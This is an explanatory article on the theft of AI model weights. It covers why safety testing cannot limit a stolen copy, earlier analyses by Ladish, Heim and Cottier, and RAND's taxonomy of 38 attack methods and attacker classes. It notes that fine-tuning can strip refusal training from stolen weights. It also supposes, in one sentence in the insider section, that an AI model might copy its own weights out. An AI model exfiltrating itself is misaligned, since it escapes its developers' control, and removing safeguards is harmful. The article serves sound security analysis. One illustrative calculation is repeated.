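# Stolen AI model weights, and why pre-deployment safety checks do not prevent their misuse

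## What does someone who copies a model's weights get?

A large AI model, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored in ordinary computer files. Weight theft, also called exfiltration, means copying those files without the developer's permission, whether by hacking, through an insider or through physical access to the machines. Anyone with the files and the matching software can run the model on other computers without the developer's involvement.

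AI companies test their most capable models before releasing them, and sometimes withhold a model or add safeguards because of the results. These decisions don't restrict what someone can do with a stolen copy, so the theft of model weights is an AI safety problem as well as a computer security problem. Whether it is dangerous in practice depends on how likely theft is, and on how much a thief would gain over the capable models that anyone can already download for free.

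### Weights, training and inference

Nearly all leading models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the result on. For example, a unit with inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b and then applies a fixed function to the sum. The model learns the w's and the b (the "bias"). The security literature usually calls all of these weights, as does RAND (2024), a US research organisation's study of how to protect weights, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. A model's architecture specifies how many layers it has and how they connect. A working model needs both its weights and its architecture, which determines how the weights are combined.

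Training sets the values of the weights. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two main stages. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each mistake to make the mistake smaller. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer shapes the base model for use. Much of that work is fine-tuning, which means further training on a comparatively small amount of data to change how the model behaves. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they generated with a stronger model.

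Running the finished model is called inference. Someone types a question, the computer turns it into numbers, and those numbers pass through the layers until an answer comes out. The weights normally don't change during this process, so a copy keeps performing as well as the original no matter how often its holder uses it.

The files are large, but not by the standards of modern storage. Take a hypothetical model with 2 trillion weights, each stored in one byte:

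2,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

A portable drive that fits in a pocket can hold that much. The same model would take up 4 terabytes in a more precise format that uses two bytes per weight. Nobody outside the leading companies knows the sizes of their current models. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, found that reported weight counts had stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped disclosing theirs, so the real figures are probably higher. In 2024, RAND put leading models in the terabytes. It also repeated a rumour that the training data for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, exceeded 10 terabytes. If both figures are right, the weights may well take up less space than the training data.

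### Using a service and holding the files

Most users never have access to the weights. They use a website or an app, or their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. The model runs on the developer's computers, which send back only the answer. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private in this way, and open-weight if anyone may download them. Both kinds are common. Stanford HAI lists a form of access for 95 notable models of 2025. Of these, 45 were available through an API, and the next largest group had open weights with no restrictions on use.

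A developer that runs a model for its users can filter out dangerous questions and answers, keep records, close the accounts of people who misuse the service, and quickly change or withdraw the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI model from the AI system built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and content processing. Someone who steals the weights gets the model but not the system. The thief loses some conveniences, such as the developer's tools for searching the web or carrying out long tasks, and would have to build or borrow substitutes, but also avoids the developer's filters, records and account bans.

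Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, said in a podcast interview that once someone has copied the weights, monitoring of the API "no longer matters because you're running it independently" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). The copy keeps behaviors that the developer trained into the weights, such as refusing certain requests, but according to Nevo the new holder can remove them by fine-tuning.

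### What the thief does not have to pay for

Making a model costs vastly more than running it. RAND gave this as a main reason to guard the weights ahead of other secrets, since they combine everything expensive about building a model, including the computing power, the data and the improvements in training methods. Someone who copies the weights doesn't need to repeat that work, but does need computing power for inference and knowledge of the architecture. RAND thought the architecture was the lesser obstacle because it is a small amount of information that many employees must know. An engineer could memorize it, and an outsider might partly work it out from the structure of the weights. Nevo added that the thief would need some skill in machine learning, and called all these requirements "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights.

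RAND's figures from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much more it costs to train a model than to use it. RAND put the cost of training GPT-4 at a reported $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. Inference, or running the trained model, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), which is about 750 words. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words. Someone using a million words a day would take about 32,000 years to use that many.

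Training has since become much more expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million to train, about six times the figure for GPT-4. The group estimated that training took the equivalent of 246 million hours on one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and multiplied that by a rental price of roughly $2 an hour. A second method, based on chip depreciation and electricity prices, gave the same result. But both methods use the same estimate of the training run's scale, which Epoch AI pieced together from what it calls often vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement is only limited confirmation. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Extrapolating from that rate gives a cost of about $1.7 billion for a comparable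 run one year after Grok 4.

Even these sums leave out most of the work, because the run that produces a named model follows a long series of experiments, abandoned ideas and unreleased models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of the models it released. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took roughly 23% and 12% of such spending. A thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of the experiments without paying for them, but only in the form of one finished model. The thief does not get the knowledge the experiments produced, the training data, the code or the people who could build the next model.

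Two trends push the cost of running a model in opposite directions. Newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so each answer takes more computation than RAND's price per token might suggest. Meanwhile, the cost of reaching any given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to calculations in Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. This fall only partly helps a thief, because some of it presumably comes from newer, more efficient models that the thief doesn't have, and it also makes the stolen level of performance cheaper for everyone else. The thief also needs enough chips to hold the whole model before it can produce any text, a fixed cost that the price per token doesn't show. Even so, these factors are far too small to close the gap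 between a few cents and hundreds of millions of dollars.

### A model's life before release

A new model's weights have existed for some time before the company announces it, which is usually when public attention starts. The table shows the usual order of the stages, although they overlap and developers often go back a step.

| Stage | What the developer does | What a copy taken at this point would contain |
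|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Trains the base model and regularly saves its weights in snapshots called checkpoints | A partly trained model; the last checkpoint is the full base model |
| Post-training and internal research | Fine-tunes the base model, compares versions, runs experiments | Several working models, some of them without any training in refusing dangerous requests |
| Internal use | Lets staff use the model for their own work, such as writing code | A complete model |
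| Pre-deployment safety checks | Tests the model for dangerous abilities and tries out its safeguards | The same complete model, or one very close to it |
| Release | Opens a service to customers, or publishes the weights | The released model; if the weights are public, there is nothing left to steal |

A pre-deployment safety check is any test or verification whose result decides whether a developer releases a model, and with what safeguards. After a worrying result, developers often release the model with extra protection rather than withhold it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, after they could not rule out through testing that their new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. A developer can also deploy a model internally, for its own staff, and may do so before the checks for a public release are complete.

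The safety check that determines whether a model is released has to come when the model is complete or nearly so, and by then its weights are worth stealing. Better planning could not change this order, because testers need a running model. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, they have to give it the task and see what it does. Developers can and do test early checkpoints, but a result from a half-trained model is weak evidence about the finished one, and each round of fine-tuning may change the behaviour that the last round of tests measured. Developers could avoid creating weights that can be stolen only by deciding, before training, not to build the model at all.

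Two known cases show that finished models can be in use well before any public release. In July 2025, an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad at the level of a human gold medallist. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026) reported in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that it was the first model the company had publicly judged too risky for public release. The complete Mythos weights were still stored on computers, and preventing their theft was a task for Anthropic's security staff, no longer for its safety testers.

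### Why nobody can take a copy back

Copying a model's weights leaves the developer's model working as before, so the only signs of theft are the traces the intruder leaves on the way in and out, and skilled intruders can leave very few. Nevo's example was the SolarWinds operation, in which a group attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to a widely used software product. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers chose more than 200 of these organisations for closer attention, including Microsoft and several US government departments. Nevo cited an estimate that the attackers had around 14 months of undetected access. They are not known to have targeted AI weights. Files of several terabytes should also be harder to move unnoticed than emails and documents, which is why RAND counts the size of the weights as an advantage for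 the defender.

Noticing the theft would help the developer close the breach, but it would not undo the copying. The owner of a stolen password can change it so that the stolen one stops working, but a developer has no similar way to disable stolen weights. The thief can run the copy without any contact with the developer, even if the developer deletes the original or trains a better model. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about models that companies publish on purpose, whose weights nobody can recall once they are out. A thief may keep a stolen model secret, in which case the police might find and seize the machine that holds it, but they could not easily establish that no other copies existed.

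A stolen copy does lose its lead over other models. Developers keep correcting and updating their own versions, while the thief's copy stays the same unless the thief does that work. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether this limits what a thief gains, since the next generation soon overtakes each model. Nevo answered that it depends on the threat. In a race between countries for the best AI, a stolen model loses some of its value as others pass it, though it could still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. Nevo worried more about abuse, where the comparison with newer models matters much less, because a model that is good enough to help someone do something terrible remains good enough after its developer builds a better one.

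## What did Ladish and Heim, and Cottier, argue in 2022?

In May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim argued in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* that careless groups could get dangerous AI by hacking careful ones. They reasoned mostly from break-ins outside AI. That December, Ben Cottier traced how AI models had spread from one organisation to another in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He found no theft in his data, but expected that to change.

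### How hacking could undo caution

Ladish worked on security at Anthropic and Heim on policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, though both wrote in a personal capacity. They wanted people who worry about humanity's long-term future to take computer security more seriously. Their main concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In outline, they argued as follows:

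1. AGI could cause disasters as grave as human extinction, so anyone who builds it has to develop, test and deploy it with extreme care.
2. States and other skilled attackers will want what AGI developers have, and some will try to steal it.
3. AI projects depend on so many people, machines and programs that defending them against such attackers is extremely difficult.
4. Attackers have already broken into comparable organisations, sometimes with modest means.
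5. There is therefore a large risk that a careless or hostile group will obtain dangerous AI, or the means to build it, by hacking a careful developer.

If this is right, a developer's careful testing does little good once someone less cautious has the same system. A less cautious actor is anyone who would use a model where its developer would not, or with weaker safeguards, whether a criminal or a rival company in a hurry. Ladish and Heim also thought better security would ease competitive pressure on developers, presumably because a company that expects rivals to steal its lead has less time to be careful. Their argument also applies to designs stolen from a chip maker, which could help a careless group catch up.

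Ladish and Heim predicted that states would go after AGI developers. They pointed to earlier espionage, such as a campaign between 2011 and 2013 in which Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 US drone companies. They also cited the $216.6 billion that investors had put into AI companies, which made these companies worth robbing for commercial reasons alone. They acknowledged that states might spy on military AI and leave AGI developers alone if they thought AGI was too distant to matter. But they expected these developers to produce things that states want before they reach AGI, such as models that write propaganda or code. A state's belief that AI will give it an advantage is also enough to motivate theft, even if the belief is wrong.

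A company developing AI has a large "attack surface", the security term for all the points at which an attacker could try to get in. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 31 authors, and each developer of such a model has a laptop and needs some access to the model. The developers also rely on layers of other people's software. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has over 20 million lines of code. An attacker might first get in through a flaw in any of these laptops or programs, or by tricking an employee. This would not always lead to the weights, because a company can keep them away from most staff and machines. Ladish and Heim also thought it difficult to keep ordinary criminals out of an AI project, and extremely difficult to keep out a state.

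### Three break-ins

Ladish and Heim gave three recent examples of successful attacks on important targets. The first involved Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments for millions of dollars. It could take full control of an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything, and its buyers used it against human rights activists. In 2020, attackers manipulated a few Twitter employees, got into the company's internal tools and took over the accounts of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others. In early 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use. Teenagers were probably behind the Twitter attack, and early signs suggested that teenagers were behind the Nvidia attack too.

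Pegasus is good evidence for the claim about states, because it shows that a government with a few million dollars could get past the defences of a company as capable as Apple. The other two cases mainly show that large technology companies had neglected ordinary precautions. Ladish and Heim wrote that good security practices could have weakened both attacks or made them much more expensive. Those two cases are therefore a reason to adopt such practices, but they are little evidence of whether a well-run company could hold off a state. The attackers succeeded in all three cases, so the cases can't show how often attackers fail, and none of the attackers was trying to steal the weights of an AI model.

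Ladish and Heim advised developers to start with simple measures, such as up-to-date devices, encryption and strong login checks, and to train staff and check their backgrounds. They wanted strategically important companies to eventually match the security of national governments. They urged developers to begin early because security is hard to add to a finished system.

### Objections from readers

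The post drew several replies on LessWrong, a discussion forum. One reader, who had worked at two of the largest US technology companies, agreed that security was vital but doubted that a company could keep out a hostile state without another state's help. Even the US intelligence agencies have never fully kept spies out of their own ranks. The reader said a truly secure developer would design and make its own hardware, run software that it had mathematically proved correct, and give no individual full control of any machine. Each change would need approval from more people than the largest plausible number of spies on the staff. If every change needs five approvals and there are at most four spies, the spies always need at least one honest colleague to agree.

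Almost no company could afford all this, and the same reader added that security slows a developer down, which lets less careful rivals pull ahead. This is a serious problem for Ladish and Heim's argument, because a careless company that overtook a careful one this way would have the most powerful model without stealing anything. Whether that would happen depends on how much security slows a developer down, which neither side estimated.

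Another reader accepted that states are very hard to stop but thought it hardly mattered, because little of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage. That was a fair description in 2022, when developers published most of their methods and rivals could read about them. The objection is weaker for weights, because nobody can reconstruct them from a paper. The reader made one exception, for AI systems whose goals conflict with those of people: "Obviously misaligned AIs should not be leaked."

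One reader wondered whether fear of theft explained why no company had yet spent a billion dollars on training a single model. Another replied that film studios spend hundreds of millions on films that anyone can copy. Companies have since kept spending more on training despite the risk of theft, which fits the second reader's view better.

### How GPT-3's abilities spread

Cottier studied what policy writers often call proliferation, the spread of a capability to more actors. Cottier's own word was diffusion, which covered trained models as well as code, data and ideas. Theft was on the list of possible routes from the introduction to the series onwards, and a later post defined the main ones:

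- **Open publication:** the developer makes the model available to the public.
- **Leak:** someone with permission to use the model publishes it without permission to do so.
- **Theft:** someone copies the model, for example by hacking the developer's private servers.
- **Extortion:** someone forces the developer to hand the model over.
- **Replication:** another group trains its own model to match the original.
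- **Incremental research:** another group changes a published method slightly and gets a comparable or better model.

Cottier counted "model stealing" attacks as replication, because the attacker trains a new model on the original's answers without accessing its files. This technique is now usually called distillation.

GPT-3 made a good test case because OpenAI described it in a paper but kept the weights. Cottier studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3 itself, over about 500 hours of research, and consulted around 30 experts. Two of the nine were clearly weaker than GPT-3 but interesting for other reasons. Many of the figures are rough estimates. The main dates are these:

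| Date | Event | Months after GPT-3's publication |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes its paper on GPT-3 | 0 |
| December 2020 | DeepMind finishes training Gopher, a better model, and keeps it private | 7 |
| May 2021 | The Korean company Naver announces HyperCLOVA, the first similar model to become public knowledge | 12 |
| December 2021 | DeepMind publishes its paper on Gopher | 19 |
| May 2022 | Meta offers researchers the weights of OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3 | 23 |
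| November 2022 | Still no model that is clearly better than GPT-3 and that anyone can download at once | 29 |

The 7-month interval is fairly firm, but the 23-month one depends on whether OPT-175B was as good as GPT-3. OPT-175B scored about 2% lower on average across 14 tests, just within the limit Cottier had set for counting a model as equal. After readers objected that it was much worse in practical use, Cottier conceded that it probably should not have counted as a successful replication. By a stricter standard, it took longer than 23 months for an equal of GPT-3 to become openly available.

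Until May 2022, new groups mainly obtained the weights of models like GPT-3 through incremental research. Cottier identified nine such models, and none of their developers made the weights widely accessible. Open publication then became the main route. Meta gave out OPT-175B only on request, but Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get it, far more people than had ever built such a model.

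The biggest obstacle for most groups was the cost of computing. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent about $12 million on GPT-3's final training run and $49 million on computing for the whole project. Two years later, Meta's equivalent costs were only about $1.7 million and $6 million, largely because of better chips. DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers, but Cottier thought they hadn't realized how useful such models would be, or how predictably they would improve with size, until OpenAI published its work. This supports the view that espionage was unimportant, at least for rich competitors. But a group without the millions of dollars needed to train a model could do little with that knowledge, so stolen weights would be far more useful to it.

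Cottier also estimated what such a group would need to run a stolen model. Running BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, for a day would cost around $240 in computing and produce 150 million words. One very good computer science graduate could set this up in about three months. The largest-scale use that Cottier thought viable would cost about $2.6 million, or 20% of the model's development cost, with a plausible range of 10% to 68%. A thief could therefore still face a substantial bill for a huge disinformation campaign.

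### Why Cottier expected more theft

Cottier knew of no theft or leak of a model like GPT-3. Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic, could not recall a theft of any machine learning model. Ladish knew of only one possible example, an exercise in which Microsoft's security testers had used deception to get to a model. But Cottier noted that a fully successful theft would go undetected. The research also relied on papers, blog posts and published code, which cover open research much better than crime. Even so, Cottier was 80% confident that open publication, replication and incremental research had been the most common and important routes.

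Cottier expected theft to become more attractive because better models would be worth more to a thief, and because developers would publish less, leaving fewer legitimate ways to get one. Cottier also expected leading models to stay at least as hard to replicate as GPT-3 had been. Developers would improve their security, but Cottier thought that stealing a model could still become cheaper than replicating it, at least for the most capable hackers, and that this might already have happened.

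An invented example shows how the comparison works. Suppose that each attempt to steal a model costs $10 million and has a one in ten chance of success. A group that can keep trying will then spend, on average,

$10 million ÷ 0.1 = $100 million

for each model it gets. That would have made no sense for a model like GPT-3 in 2022, when Meta could build a rough equivalent for about $6 million in computing. It would be cheap compared with the estimated $490 million for Grok 4. Better security raises the price of an attempt or lowers the chance of success, so a developer can push the figure back up. Cottier called the claims about theft uncertain and thought they deserved at least another month of research.

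The case studies also describe a model, Gopher, whose spread depended almost entirely on its developer's security. Gopher existed for a year before DeepMind published anything about it. Cottier estimated that the paper could have appeared nine months earlier, and GPT-3's four months earlier. Both delays seem to have been partly deliberate, to give the developers time to understand possible harms before others gained access. Cottier thought the delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly. If someone had stolen Gopher in early 2021, most of that benefit would have been lost.

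This matters for safety only if the spread of powerful models is bad. Cottier thought it was, on balance, because someone is more likely to use a model badly when more people have it, and because closer competition leaves less room for caution. But spread also lets outsiders scrutinise the leading companies, gives more researchers the means to work on safety, and helps people defend themselves against AI misuse. Cottier had not weighed these effects thoroughly and offered the judgement as a best guess.

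### How the forecasts have fared

Cottier gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become less open about their language models, and they have since done so. The developers of all nine models in the case studies had published details of the models' architecture and training. Stanford HAI found that by 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed even the number of weights in their leading models. Training costs have also risen, as Cottier's argument required. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training cost is about 40 times Cottier's estimate for GPT-3's final training run, although the two used different methods.

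Two other forecasts, both Cottier's, suggest there will be less reason to steal models. Cottier gave a 70% chance that, for the next five years, at least one developer would keep matching the best models within a year and deliberately share what it built. With about a year left, this forecast is holding, and open-weight models now trail the leading closed ones by months. Cottier also expected models of GPT-3's level to spread faster as computing became cheaper and training methods improved. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, later explained how this can happen even as leading models become more expensive. Greater efficiency lets more groups train a model of any given ability, but it also lets developers reach higher performance with the same resources. Old models therefore become less worth stealing, though most groups may still be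 unable to train the newest ones.

Later research has supported Ladish and Heim's judgement that developers' security was inadequate. RAND concluded in 2024 that, if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would require far more investment than developers seemed likely to make. Ladish and Heim's forecast that states would increasingly target AGI developers is much harder to check. Outsiders and insiders have since breached AI companies, but undetected thefts can't be counted. The claim that AGI could cause human extinction is still a forecast.

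The shorter wait for open models affects both whether a theft is worthwhile and when it is most useful. When GPT-3 came out, a thief who copied a model three months before its release would have had it for 26 months before the public got an equivalent, compared with 23 if they had copied it at release. If the wait is only six months, the same early theft extends the thief's lead by half, from six months to nine.

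## How could a model that was never released be stolen?

Withholding a model prevents outsiders from sending it questions, but this blocks only a few of the ways to steal it. RAND's 2024 study lists 38 attack methods, and only three depend mainly on sending the model questions. In those three, an attacker might try to work out the weights from a very large number of answers, train an imitation on those answers (distillation), or word a request so that a model that can run programs runs the attacker's code. The other 35 are ways to get at the files, or at the people and machines around them, and can work whether or not the model has been released.

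Withholding a model makes its weights easier to isolate from the internet, because the model can run on fewer machines with fewer connections than a public service that has to be online around the clock. But this only helps if the developer actually isolates the weights, and a model that staff use every day still needs some link to their computers.

### Where the weights are kept

RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect a model's weights: training, research, use by the developer's own staff, use through a public service, and use by another organisation that runs the model on its own machines. Withholding the model removes only the public service, so the developer still has to protect the weights in the other four settings.

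During training, the weights are in the chips' memory and in checkpoints saved to storage. The engineers who run the training and the administrators who maintain the machines can typically reach the checkpoints. If the developer rents its computers, some of the cloud company's staff may be able to reach them too. RAND points out that cleaners and repair workers may also have access to a room that holds a sensitive machine, and an attacker could pose as one of them.

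Researchers keep using a model's weights after training. According to RAND, most work with a model doesn't require reading the whole file, so a developer could limit researchers to software that doesn't give them access to it. Without such software, each researcher with access to the files could copy them. Researchers' tools are another weakness. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that machine learning infrastructure was "shockingly insecure", partly because companies rush products to market. The documentation of some widely used tools includes warnings against using them where security matters.

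Once staff use the model for their own work, it runs on internal servers that hold the complete weights, although most employees see only a chat window or a coding tool. Experts told RAND that even systems with several layers of protection can have "break glass" access, an override for emergencies or legal requests that may give a few people every relevant encryption key. Some of those people may work in legal departments and know little about computer security, which makes them easier to trick.

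Attackers could also find a model's weights in backups or forgotten copies. A researcher may make a temporary copy and never delete it, or old checkpoints may stay in storage after training ends. The security team may not know that these files exist. Uber kept backups of customer data in a less secure environment, separate from its live service, and attackers got into that environment.

A developer may also give a partner access to a model it has withheld from the public. If the partner runs the model on its own machines, the partner's administrators can reach the weights, and the developer depends on security it doesn't control. The weights stay on the developer's servers if the partner only sends questions there.

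### Which attackers could do what

RAND tried to estimate which attackers could use which methods. It interviewed 32 people: six government specialists in information security, six experts from the security industry, 14 senior staff of leading AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND listed a method if it found evidence of a real attack that used it. It also listed some methods without such evidence, either because most of the experts who commented thought an emerging method was likely to work, or because several knew of cases that weren't public.

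The experts then scored each method's chance of success from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker. A score of 1 means up to 20%, and 5 means more than 80%. They revised the scores over several rounds and in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, so each published score is a rough consensus, not a true average.

The table shows RAND's five classes, which it calls operational capacities (OC). For each class, the last column counts the methods that RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* scores at 4 or 5, meaning a chance of at least 60%.

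| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Methods scored 4 or 5 (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | 0 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access | 13 |
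| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | 18 |
| OC5 | 1,000 leading specialists, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | 29 |

A high score doesn't mean that the attacker would probably get the weights. It refers to a single step towards them, taken by whoever in that class is best at it. The experts also assumed an ordinary technology company with only basic security as the target, except where a method is meant to defeat a particular defence. A leading AI company should be harder to attack than that, though a single success may be enough. If one operation has a 30% chance, for example, and five attackers each try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

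1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

### Nine kinds of attack

RAND sorted the 38 methods into nine categories, four of which cover ordinary hacking. One of these is running unauthorised code by exploiting a flaw in software. Attackers got into LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, through a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee hadn't installed the update. Flaws the maker doesn't know about, called zero-days, are more valuable because no update exists. Dealers have paid between $10,000 and $2.5 million for one.

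Attackers can also steal a legitimate user's password or other credentials. In 2015, hackers sent deceptive emails to staff at a Ukrainian power distribution company, collected their logins and gained control of part of the country's electricity grid. A more ambitious attacker might undermine the system that decides whose credentials are valid. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, which issued the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. They produced false certificates, which exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. Other attackers avoid the main defences and look for a badly configured server or a stray copy. A thief who took a laptop from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs got records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel, although the laptop later turned up with its data intact.

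The category of AI-specific attacks covers the three methods that query a model, flaws in machine-learning software, and deliberate tampering with that software. RAND's closest parallel from outside AI is COMP128, an algorithm for verifying a phone's identity on a mobile network. Attackers could work out its secret key by using the algorithm repeatedly.

Another category covers unusual ways of reaching data or networks. Computers give off sound, heat and radio waves that can reveal what they are processing. The CIA once used microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to pick up signals from its cipher machine. Many experts thought such signals far too slow to carry terabytes of weights, but they could reveal a key that unlocks the weights. The category also includes attacks on "air-gapped" networks, which have no internet connection. Even so, one expert told RAND that secret government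 networks of this kind accidentally communicated with the outside about 300 times a year.

Physical attacks range from theft to war. Attackers posing as night cleaners installed keystroke recorders at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London. Soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup. In a supply chain attack, the attacker goes through another company's products or services. Hackers reached the US retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. The ninth category, human intelligence, means getting information through people. Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of Israel's biological research institute, passed information about chemical and biological weapons research to the Soviet Union.

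RAND counted eight methods that only OC4 and OC5 attackers could feasibly use, although nine fit that description in its table of scores:

- building a hidden weakness into a security product
- working out the weights from the model's answers
- reading signals that leak from hardware
- defeating electronic locks and cameras
- breaking into specially protected hardware
- an armed break-in
- a military takeover
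- placing a trained agent in a job at the company
- gaining leverage over the company, for example as an investor

A military takeover scores only 2 even for OC5, because the scores reflect an attacker's willingness to act, and few states would risk the retaliation.

### Why one strong defence doesn't make up for a weak one

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that real attacks usually combine several methods. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, used at least four zero-days. According to press reports that RAND cites, the attackers also hacked five suppliers and set up front companies to get one mechanic with a USB drive into the plant.

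A defender can stop such an operation by blocking any step that it can't do without. But the attacker can then try a different route. Suppose there are three independent routes to the weights, and each gives an attacker a 30% chance. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

Suppose, for illustration, that there are three independent routes to stealing a model's weights, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%. If the developer closes one route completely, the risk falls only to 1 − 0.7² = 51%, and further spending on that route achieves nothing. Halving the risk on all three routes lowers the total to 1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%. This example shows why RAND advised developers to cover every category of attack. Encryption, for example, protects the weights if someone steals a disk, but not if the thief has bribed an administrator who holds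 the key.

### Why insiders worried the experts

The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. An employee may already have access that an outside group would need months to obtain. RAND scores bribery and extortion at 1 for a lone professional hacker and 4 for OC3.

Recruiters can also lie about who they are and what they want, which makes employees easier to recruit. RAND gives the example of an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast and is told that handing over information will slow it down. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade because she opposed US policy in Central America. Other insiders do harm by accident, by misconfiguring a system or falling for a deceptive email. An AI model running on its developer's systems might also, in principle, copy its own weights out of them.

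Nevo used a simple calculation to show how the risk grows with the number of people. Suppose 50 employees can copy the weights, and the company is 98% sure of each one. If they act independently, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

That leaves a 64% chance of at least one leak. With 20 such employees, it would be 33%. The result depends heavily on the assumed 2% risk per person, for which Nevo offered no data. If the risk were 0.1%, the chance of a leak among 50 people would be about 5%. Nevo was pessimistic because the weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives attackers good reason to bribe or threaten staff.

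Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later asked 20 experts about the theft of research ideas rather than weights. They rated human routes as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. The results probably differ from those for weights because an employee can give away an idea in conversation, while a thief who wants the weights has to move terabytes of data.

### Where the experts disagreed

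RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical attacks, supply chains, human intelligence operations and the abilities of states. Less public research exists on these subjects, and several of the government specialists may have known things they couldn't share. Opinions on how hard it is to work out a model's weights from its answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

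They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a developer can't secure the weights without drastically cutting that number, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Nevo's calculation supports the first group only if the risk per employee is near 2%.

RAND gave several reasons why its scores might be too low. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of major state attacks they know about never become public, so a list based on public cases will miss some methods. States can also reuse tools they have already paid for, so each new attack costs them less than it would from scratch. The scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that some could change substantially.

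### How AI changes what attackers can do

RAND marked seven methods as likely to change very rapidly: deceiving employees, cracking passwords and the five AI-specific attacks. It didn't mark the discovery of zero-days. Two years later, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues wrote in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that AI's growing abilities let attackers find vulnerabilities and launch or scale up attacks. They drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations.

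Expectations about AI-enabled attacks have changed quickly. In November 2025, Hodgson, Horton and Malone, in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, still described the attacks' precise capabilities and timing as unknown, though they told governments to prepare. In August 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined dozens of others in an open letter warning that little time was left to strengthen defences (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). The signatories know their own models well, but a warning is weaker evidence than test results or a count of real attacks.

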